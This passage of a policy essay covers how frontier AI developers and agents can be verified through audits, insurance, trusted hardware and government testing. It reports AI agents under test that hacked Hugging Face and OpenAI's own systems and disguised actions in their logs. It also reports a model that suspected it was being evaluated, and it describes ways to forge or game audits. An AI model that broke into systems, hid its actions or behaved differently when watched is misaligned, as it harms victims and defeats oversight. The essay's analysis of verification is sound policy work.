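For example, a developer might claim that only 20 employees can copy its most capable model. An AAL-1 auditor might read the company's list of those employees. An AAL-2 auditor might also inspect the access records and interview staff. An AAL-4 auditor would need to show that the records were complete and that nobody had built a hidden way around the controls.

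The levels mainly address developers deceiving auditors, but an auditor with excellent access can still write a lenient report. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between auditing and AI companies, in either direction, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

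### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The core of the attack began on 8 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

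OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company then brought in outsiders. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed how the agents had behaved. This second inquiry is a useful test of voluntary verification because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms and weaknesses in detail.

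Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which was unusually good access for outside assessors. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, then provided many more after the investigators pointed out gaps.

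But OpenAI also had a lot of control over the inquiry and the published report. It chose the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded both earlier misbehaviour during training and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far its security had failed and whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to describe the terms in general, and it states that, apart from those noted in the report, OpenAI made no redactions that were important to METR's conclusions.

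METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to run OpenAI's models on the records. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI therefore supplied the resources for an inquiry into its own agents. This seems a fairly weak reason for METR to be lenient, because it used the credits for the investigation and made no profit from them.

The credits caused a more practical problem. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR saw no clear case of it lying but could not rule it out. A model from another company might have been a better choice, if OpenAI could run it without sending confidential records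 outside the company.

The investigators also had to trust much of their evidence, because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on the company's assurance that nobody had edited the records. The agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of those records. METR found only small, obvious cases, but more skilful deception would have been harder to find.

METR's dependence on future invitations probably matters more than the credits. It acknowledges worrying that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators again. It says this worry affected some decisions during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An unpaid verifier can therefore face much the same pressure as a paid one if it needs the developer's permission to work. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief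 independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested legislation that would require such access after sufficiently serious incidents and give investigators the powers and editorial independence that US plane crash investigators have.

### Models that suspect a test

A verified party can also behave differently during an inspection. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day, so it was important that the repeat visits were unannounced.

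AI models may do something similar. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would elsewhere, so this does not show that the results were wrong. But a verifier cannot tell from the test alone whether the model behaved differently because it suspected one.

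Paying the verifier differently would not solve this problem. Repeating the test might not help either, because a model that recognised the test the first time would probably recognise it again, and the second result would make the misleading first result look reliable. Verifiers could instead compare test results with records of what the model does in ordinary use. Insurers of AI agents may be well placed to do this if they can see their clients' logs.

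### Ways to oversee verifiers

Governments can oversee verifiers in several ways, most of which work better together.

| Method | What it achieves | Main difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Keeps out unqualified verifiers and lets the state remove bad ones | Somebody has to notice the bad work |
| Random assignment | Stops developers from choosing a lenient verifier | Few verifiers are qualified, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems |
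| Pooled fees | Stops a developer from rewarding or punishing its verifier through pay | A fund has to set a fee high enough for thorough work |
| Repeat checks | Expose inaccurate reports | They need a second qualified team with the same access |
| Liability for false reports | Makes the verifier pay for misleading people | A verifier cannot pay for a catastrophe, and an honest mistake can look like a lie |

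Licensing is the most popular way to oversee verifiers. California will approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the FRONTIER Act would license them. Gujarat also certified its auditors and could have removed those that filed false reports, but this did little good under the old system because nobody routinely checked the readings. Licensing is more useful if the state can also repeat some of the verifiers' work, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

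The auditor that would lose $6 million by being honest shows how many repeat checks might be necessary. Suppose the government repeats a share r of all audits, a repeat check detects a lenient report with probability d, and the auditor then loses its licence, which is worth P. Leniency is a bad bet if

r × d × P > $6 million

If the licence is worth $30 million and a repeat check detects half of all lenient reports, the government has to repeat more than 40 percent of audits. Repeating 20 percent, which worked in Gujarat, would be enough only if the penalty were more than $60 million.

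Gujarat also had many more audits. If each audit has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat check, an auditor with 15 clients has about a 96 percent chance of facing at least one. A frontier auditor with two clients has only a 36 percent chance. Repeating a small, unpredictable part of every frontier audit would therefore make more sense than repeating a few audits in full.

Random assignment and pooled fees directly address the verifier's incentive to please its client. Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act use neither and let the developer choose its verifier. A frontier auditor needs months to understand a company, so randomly assigning a new one each year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A developer might get a randomly chosen auditor for three years, with the right to object to one that also works for a competitor. This would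 reduce the competition that supporters of private verifiers value, but auditors could still compete on quality to join the approved pool.

Liability would make verifiers more careful, but most of them are small compared with the harm they might overlook. Almost any AI catastrophe would cause more damage than an auditor with $20 million of assets could pay for, and the threat of ruin might drive good firms out of the market. The FRONTIER Act instead protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. A reasonable version of this protection would leave auditors liable for reports they knew to be false or had no basis for, but limit damages to what they could realistically pay.

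Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress set up in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could probably hire specialists and update its methods faster than a government department, but it would need funding that the AI companies could not cut off.

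### Whether policing verifiers takes less expertise

Weil doubts that governments can oversee verifiers well. A public body would need enough expertise to question the verifiers' technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that if a government could reliably create such a body, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

One reply is that overseeing verifiers takes fewer experts than doing all their work. Suppose a thorough audit takes ten person-years and ten developers each need one every year. A government that did all the audits itself would need 100 specialists, while one that repeated a fifth of the work would need about 20. Some oversight takes almost no knowledge of AI, such as assigning auditors at random, collecting a fixed fee or checking whether an auditor owns shares in its client.

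This reply is stronger for factual questions than for judgments about risk. If an auditor reports that it ran 500 tests or inspected a year of access records, a small team can check some of those tests or records. But if one verifier thinks a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks 5 percent, an official needs to understand the evidence about as well as the verifiers do to decide who is right. A small team could include people with that expertise, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

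Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test frontier models. They could repeat parts of private audits without taking over the rest. This would not guarantee independence, since a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may prefer not to hear about problems.

Weil's alternative only partly avoids the problem. For ordinary losses, claims will eventually expose a careless insurer, so the government needs to know little about AI. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and therefore adds public oversight and liability for false assessments. Regulators and courts would then have to recognise a false assessment of catastrophic risk before any catastrophe had happened, which takes much the same expertise as policing an IVO.

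## What each model makes developers and agents reveal

Evidence that helps a verifier judge a developer can also help someone harm that developer. For example, an auditor can use a list of gaps in a company's security to judge how easily a thief could steal a model, but a thief could use the same list to plan the theft. Developers and the owners of agents therefore have legitimate reasons to limit what verifiers see. They may also want to hide embarrassing facts, and outsiders often cannot tell why they are withholding something.

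### What a check can expose

| Information | Why a verifier may want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To run tests that the public product does not allow, such as examining activity inside the model | A thief gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | To learn whether the developer trained the model on the test questions | A competitor copies them |
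| Security weaknesses | To judge how easily somebody could steal or tamper with a model | An attacker exploits them before the developer fixes them |
| An agent's logs | To establish what the agent did and whether a claim is valid | A reader learns its owner's prices, plans or passwords |
| Other people's data | It usually comes with the logs | People who never agreed to the check lose their privacy |

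Verifiers also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees them can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data for roughly half of the 31 models examined.

The people whose data appears in an agent's logs have the least control over who reads it. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns*, describes someone who tried a new Meta tool while selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. If an insured agent handled a sale like this, its log might contain the buyer's messages and home address. The seller could agree to let an insurer read the log, but nobody would have asked the buyer.

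The arrangements differ in who sees private material and what those people can do with it.

| Arrangement | Who sees private material | Who may pass it on | Who could use it against the verified party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured agent | The chosen insurers, and the adjudicator in a dispute | The insurers, as far as the policy allows | An insurer that raises the premium or refuses a claim; a user who makes one |
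| Voluntary audit in California | The auditor, as far as the contract allows | The client, which receives the report | People who sue, if a court orders the client to produce the report |
| Compulsory audit in Illinois | The auditor, under the developer's security rules | The developer, which must publish a redacted report | The Attorney General; people who sue under other laws |
| Federal assessment under the FRONTIER Act | The IVO and the Under Secretary | The IVO, which must send its report to the government | The government, which could restrict the model |
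| Compulsory insurance | The insurer and any specialists it hires | The insurer, which would have to disclose its assessment | The insurer, regulators and people who sue |
| Confidential government testing | The testers, and perhaps other agencies | The government | The same government, as a regulator or customer |

### Does insurance replace surveillance?

Hu and Chen present insured agents as a way to avoid surveillance. They associate traditional insurance with leaks of private data and companies that profit from watching people. In their scheme, an agent "selectively discloses information to a chosen insurer", and no central authority forces it to publish anything.

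Letting an agent choose which insurer reads its logs is more private than posting them on a public blockchain for anyone to check. But the insurer decides what it needs to read before it will sell a policy, and if every insurer asks for complete logs, being able to choose among them does little for privacy.

Hu and Chen expect insurers to monitor agents continuously, because the insurers' own money is at risk. The car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied removed its tracking device after six months at most, whereas an agent's insurer could keep monitoring it for as long as the policy lasted. With the proposed layers of insurers, more companies would see the agent's records, and the adjudicator might also see them in a dispute.

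Other companies could see the data as well. Hu and Chen suggest reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another insurer to take on part of its risk. The reinsurer may want to examine the records behind that risk, although summaries of past losses might be enough. Insurers may also turn to specialist data suppliers. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviews Erin Kenneally, whose start-up DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is even roughly right, insurers will need more information than their usual cybersecurity questionnaires collect.

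A large insurer could also learn things that no single client had disclosed. If it covered 5,000 purchasing agents that each negotiated with 200 suppliers a year, its records could describe up to a million business relationships, including the lowest price each supplier was willing to accept. The suppliers' competitors and customers would value this information. Even if every client joined voluntarily, such a central database would be much of what people fear from surveillance.

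Better design could prevent a lot of this. Hu and Chen call for "least-privilege audits", which reveal only what a claim requires. For a precise rule, such as a ban on transfers above one ether, a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) could check 10,000 transactions and report only the number of violations to the insurer.

This works less well for vague duties. If a user complains that an agent negotiated badly, somebody probably has to read the negotiation. The insurer could open that record only after a claim, but it would then notice less misconduct on its own, and the scheme deters cheating only if insurers detect most of it. Policies could also require insurers to delete old logs and forbid them to use the data for other purposes. Hu and Chen treat the conflict between privacy and accountability as an open research problem. Their mechanism keeps logs away from the public,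 but how closely insurers would watch agents depends on policy terms that nobody has written yet.

### What Illinois tells the public and the state

Illinois's compulsory audit gives the auditor much more information than it gives the state. The Illinois General Assembly's Act lets the auditor read the full versions of everything the developer has published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an auditor that leaves without notes may struggle to defend its findings if the developer later disputes them.

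Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

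The two state offices can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions first. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that only 20 employees can copy its best model, and the auditor finds that 300 contractors can copy it too. The developer might argue that the number of contractors is a cybersecurity secret. Hiding the broken promise itself would be harder to justify, so readers would probably learn that there was a problem but not how serious it was. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the published report does not comply with the Act, but would have to judge the redactions without seeing what they cover. The Act does not require the auditor, which has seen everything, to approve the redactions.

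The state might get the full report in some other way. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes in the two offices' possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the offices to obtain some. The Act doesn't specify how, but a developer might hand over its report voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit.

The developer has to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This could matter to people harmed by a model, who cannot sue a developer for breaking the Act but keep any rights they have under other laws. Someone who sued for negligence in 2032 could ask the court to make the developer produce its 2028 report. The exemption from public-records requests would not prevent this, because it covers only copies that the state holds.

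Illinois requires developers to send its emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule that the developer proposes. Officials must limit access to staff who need the information. The state could protect full audit reports in the same way, for example by letting a few officials read them in a secure room. Those officials could then judge whether the redactions were justified without revealing more secrets to the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

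### Confidential testing by governments

Confidential government testing may reveal the most to officials and the least to the public. The US framework is unpublished, so outsiders do not know what developers hand over, how long officials keep it or which agencies can see it. Testing is also a risk for developers, because the same government may later regulate them or decide whether to buy from them.

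Officials may not want to show a private company their test of whether a model can help design a nerve agent, because the test itself may contain dangerous information. Developers are just as reluctant to give officials a model's weights, but Mark Warner's bill would require them to do so before release.

Some governments have tried a method that would let both sides keep their secrets. In 2024 the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic tried it on protected hardware, using five items from a biology dataset. They ran these on GPT-2, an old public model, so the trial could test the method but not the safety of an important model. Trask and colleagues report a more realistic trial with Singapore's AI safety institute. It used private questions about harmful content in Singapore to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model.

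### How to check a secret without seeing it

Three techniques make such tests possible, at least in principle.

A cryptographic commitment identifies the model a developer is making claims about. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short digital fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, but changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint, so a model substituted later won't match. The commitment doesn't show whether the model is safe.

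A TEE can link that fingerprint to a test result. Its chip encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign an attestation that identifies exactly what software the TEE is running. Outsiders compare the attestation with software they have inspected and send their confidential files only if the two match. The inspection is essential because the TEE would also produce a valid attestation for a program that copies those files to an outside computer.

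A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 90 percent on a test, without disclosing the weights. Unlike a TEE, a zero-knowledge proof does not require anyone to trust a chip maker. However, producing one is extremely slow for large models. According to *DiFR* (2025), one proof system needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. The model takes one step for each token, or word fragment, that it writes, so proving one answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. At that rate, a test with 1,000 such answers would take one machine about 50 years.

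Faster methods reveal more about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its method checks only the values along a path through the model, and prepares and verifies a proof in milliseconds. But the proof must include some of the model's weights. A developer might accept this for an occasional check, but probably not if thousands of strangers could each request one.

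TEEs are more practical for now. They slow a program by a roughly constant factor, while the computation needed for a zero-knowledge proof grows with the complexity of what it has to prove (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

### An audit that hides both the model and the questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other.

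1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on a program that will mark the answers.
2. A TEE starts with publicly available software. It produces an attestation and a new encryption key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model for the TEE and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking program. Neither can read what the other has uploaded.
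4. The marking program puts the questions to the model inside the TEE. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated space that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system.
5. The TEE releases a single overall score. A second attestation ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program, and goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE compares the model's fingerprint with the log and refuses to run a different model. Each answer comes with an attestation that connects it to the audited model. If an answer causes harm, the customer can show this evidence to a regulator.

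Schnabl and colleagues tried the design with Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, and 500 questions from each of three public tests. The trial showed that the method works, but neither the weights nor the questions were secret.

Their TEE had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so the test was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on similar ordinary processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. These prices make the TEE about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which leaves out the TEE's own overhead. Most of the gap comes from the missing GPU, and newer TEEs can include one. Schnabl and colleagues expect the gap to fall to as little as five times, while Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5 percent computing overhead.

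Trask and colleagues then used a TEE with a GPU to test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on confidential questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. The trial appears to be the first to protect both one organisation's advanced proprietary model and another's secret test.

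However, the protection was incomplete. Gemini relies on proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect, so AVERI could not rule out that hidden code would copy the questions. The test also ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it still had to trust Google, whose model it was testing. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software that managed the test.

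Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review held them back more than computing did. This may change if developers and auditors adopt standard contracts and software.

### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker can sometimes learn what a TEE is doing from side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory. Direct access to the machine makes attacks easier. Imamura describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals between the processor and memory, from which they could extract the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest developer with such a key could forge the result of an audit that never took place.

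AMD and Intel do not promise to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because its technology was never meant to stop them, and Intel (2025) takes a similar position. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia's protected GPUs are also hard for outside researchers to examine because the system is proprietary and very complex.

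Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company host the hardware and suggests cloud providers, which tightly control access to their data centres. That is sensible for most software, but the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models. A developer's rival could host its audit, though the developer might then worry about the safety of its own weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people can decide which attestation to trust. This makes a forged result less likely to fool everyone but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model.

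### What an attested score leaves out

An attestation covers one exact version of a model, so it goes out of date if the weights change at all. A developer could pass an audit with one model and sell another, and customers can detect a change only if the service they use runs on hardware that can attest to its software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already sells such a service, which lets customers verify that it is running the approved versions of the model and its standing instructions.

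Even an honest developer may have to test something slightly different from its product. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama 3.1 to fit it into their TEE. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, while a fuller version running on a GPU answered 58.9 percent correctly and could handle longer texts. A TEE can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

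Developers can also choose which results to show. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones, each with a genuine attestation. Customers and regulators can prevent this by naming in advance the tests they require.

Much of what an auditor needs to know never passes through a computer program, so a TEE cannot establish, for example, whether a manager ignored a warning or whether employees share passwords. For such questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR had trouble with an AI assistant that made unnoticed errors, so somebody would probably need to check the summaries.

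Revealing less can also make an audit worse. A program that returned only a score would probably not have detected the gaps METR's investigators found in OpenAI's first batch of records. Fixed tests are best for questions the auditor can define in advance, but investigating something unexpected requires people who can look around.

### Whether compulsion or design matters more

Privacy probably depends more on how access is designed than on whether verification is compulsory. A law could require every frontier developer to have its models tested inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that releases only one score. A voluntary insurance policy could let several companies watch everything an agent does in real time. The developer would have no choice, but it would reveal much less than the agent.

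Whether verification is compulsory still matters, because a volunteer can refuse a bad request before handing anything over, which gives it some power to negotiate. That power is weak if customers insist on coverage and all insurers ask for the same data. Leaving an insurer also doesn't erase the logs that the insurer has already read. Under compulsory verification, a government can expand its demands, for example from a score one year to full records the next, unless a constitution or a court stops it.

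Laws can also improve voluntary checks, especially for people who never agreed to them. The keyboard's buyer has no contract with the seller's insurer, so they cannot negotiate its terms. A legal duty to delete logs once the deadline for claims passes would protect that buyer better than the seller's freedom to choose an insurer.

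## Whether consent to verification is free, and what limits compulsion

Refusing a voluntary check became riskier in 2026 for two reasons. Insurers began excluding AI from the ordinary policies that many customers expect their suppliers to have. US officials also asked a frontier developer to restrict a new model, less than two weeks after forcing a rival's best models off the market.

### When other people's disclosure forces yours

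In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) looks at unraveling from the position of someone who would rather not disclose, and argues that people can lose their privacy even if they fully control their information. Once most careful drivers let their insurer monitor them, for example, the rest may look suspicious and find it too expensive to refuse.

One of Peppet's students faced this problem while looking for a job. Another candidate was telling every interviewer that she did not want children in the next five years, so the other women had to say something similar or risk employers assuming that they did. Nobody ordered them to disclose anything, and a legal right to keep the information private would not have helped.

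Companies that sell AI agents could face similar pressure. Suppose 45 of the 50 companies that sell purchasing agents let an insurer read their complete logs. Buyers will wonder what the other five are hiding. One of the five may have refused because it promised its clients confidentiality, but to a buyer it looks much like a company whose agents cheat. Peppet also discusses sellers who don't know the quality of their own goods and can't prove their ignorance. A start-up that couldn't afford to test whether its model helps people make weapons is in this position, because customers can't tell it from a developer that ran the test and hid the result.

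Peppet acknowledges the reply that bad drivers have no right to stay silent and let careful drivers pay for their accidents. This reply is even stronger against frontier developers, whose silence can endanger strangers and who have trade secrets but no personal privacy to protect. It is weaker against the owners of AI agents, because much of what an agent logs is unrelated to risk. One remedy Peppet considers is restricting how companies use information, even when people disclose it willingly. For example, a law could let an insurer search an agent's logs for unauthorised payments but not for the highest price its owner would pay.

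### When insurers stop covering AI

State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. An insurer with approval can still choose to cover the damage. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal when companies next renew their policies.

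Suppose a small company sells hospitals an AI agent that schedules appointments. The hospitals' contracts require the company to insure against any harm the agent causes, and its general liability policy has never mentioned AI. If the renewed policy excludes AI, the company has to buy separate coverage or break its contracts. Beazley already asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, and AIUC's insurance comes with outside tests. The company can accept checks like these, persuade the hospitals to drop their requirement, or lose the hospitals' business.

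CSIS argues that an activity is "effectively prohibited" for many and perhaps most American businesses if they cannot insure it. This is probably too strong for the largest companies, but it fits small suppliers better. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of coverage and that Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, yet both still have many customers.

Even for them, losing business by refusing is different from being forbidden to refuse. The scheduling company can look for customers who don't ask for insurance, or sell a version without AI, and it pays no fine for staying uninsured. The hospitals also have a right to choose their suppliers, which would mean little if they had to accept unchecked products. A common test of coercion is whether someone threatens to make you worse off than you are entitled to be. The company is not entitled to the hospitals'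 business, so by this test the hospitals are making a conditional offer, not a threat.

The difference matters less if every insurer sets the same conditions. Many build their policies from the same standard wording, so shopping around may not help. The company also has nobody to appeal to. As CSIS points out, insurers are not democratically accountable, and state regulators generally don't tell them which risks to cover. An insurer can reject an applicant without publishing a standard or holding a hearing, which a government agency often cannot do. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs, partly so that insurers have enough evidence to offer coverage on stated conditions instead of refusing it.

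### The US government's requests in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government in court.

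The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners can have a model to themselves. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The same article argues that the president could not lawfully have made the framework compulsory, because the order does not rely on any statute. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that major developers might decline to take part.

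Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

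The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to David Sacks, as summarised by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and says it revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

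Both accounts suggest that cooperation offered limited protection against compulsion. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and other outsiders, but this did not prevent the order. According to Sacks, the order came because Anthropic had turned down an earlier request.

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request but did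 not want this to become "the long-term default".

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments. Fable came back online on 1 July. A week later, news spread that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said testing was voluntary and release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

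In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the finished framework. The groups, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress, accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

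### Is this licensing?

Conner argued in Lawfare in October that this is licensing in practice. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, explains that no single step created a licensing system, but the steps together let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI may have agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner adds that secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. For example, the government could treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

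Conner's think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary approval system.

Approving individual customers is very close to licensing, but the evidence that the government punishes developers for declining to take part in the framework is weaker. Anthropic had not skipped a government review, and the stated reason for the order was a security flaw reported after launch. The episode shows that the government can remove a model, but not that it will punish a developer for declining. A better test would be a leading developer that openly declined and released its model anyway. The White House's account would be more credible if that developer suffered no consequences. It would also be more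 credible if officials published the framework, because developers could then see whether it lets them decline.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. The letter, which Bloomberg published, cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a prompt to a model and reading its reply counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights or the code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Restrictions this short can easily end before a court rules on them.

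### What limits open compulsion

An agency that regulates companies under ordinary US federal law usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of these procedures, which is partly why Commerce could act by letter. In the European Union, a developer that the Commission fines over a general-purpose model can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

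The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court allowed this because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry and the law met three conditions:

- The state had a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant were necessary to serve that interest.
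- The law told owners what to expect and limited the inspectors' discretion, much as a warrant would.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. An owner who refused could spend six months in jail, and the Court ruled against the law because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they risked punishment. It also held that hotels were not closely regulated, and said it had recognised only four industries that were: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

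Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry yet, because the first US laws aimed at its developers took effect only in 2026. A government could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as a junkyard, but a law that let developers object before a judge would be legally safer. Giving developers that chance would make surprise inspections harder, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that surprise inspections are valuable. Under *Patel*, inspectors can still surprise a business if they first get a warrant.

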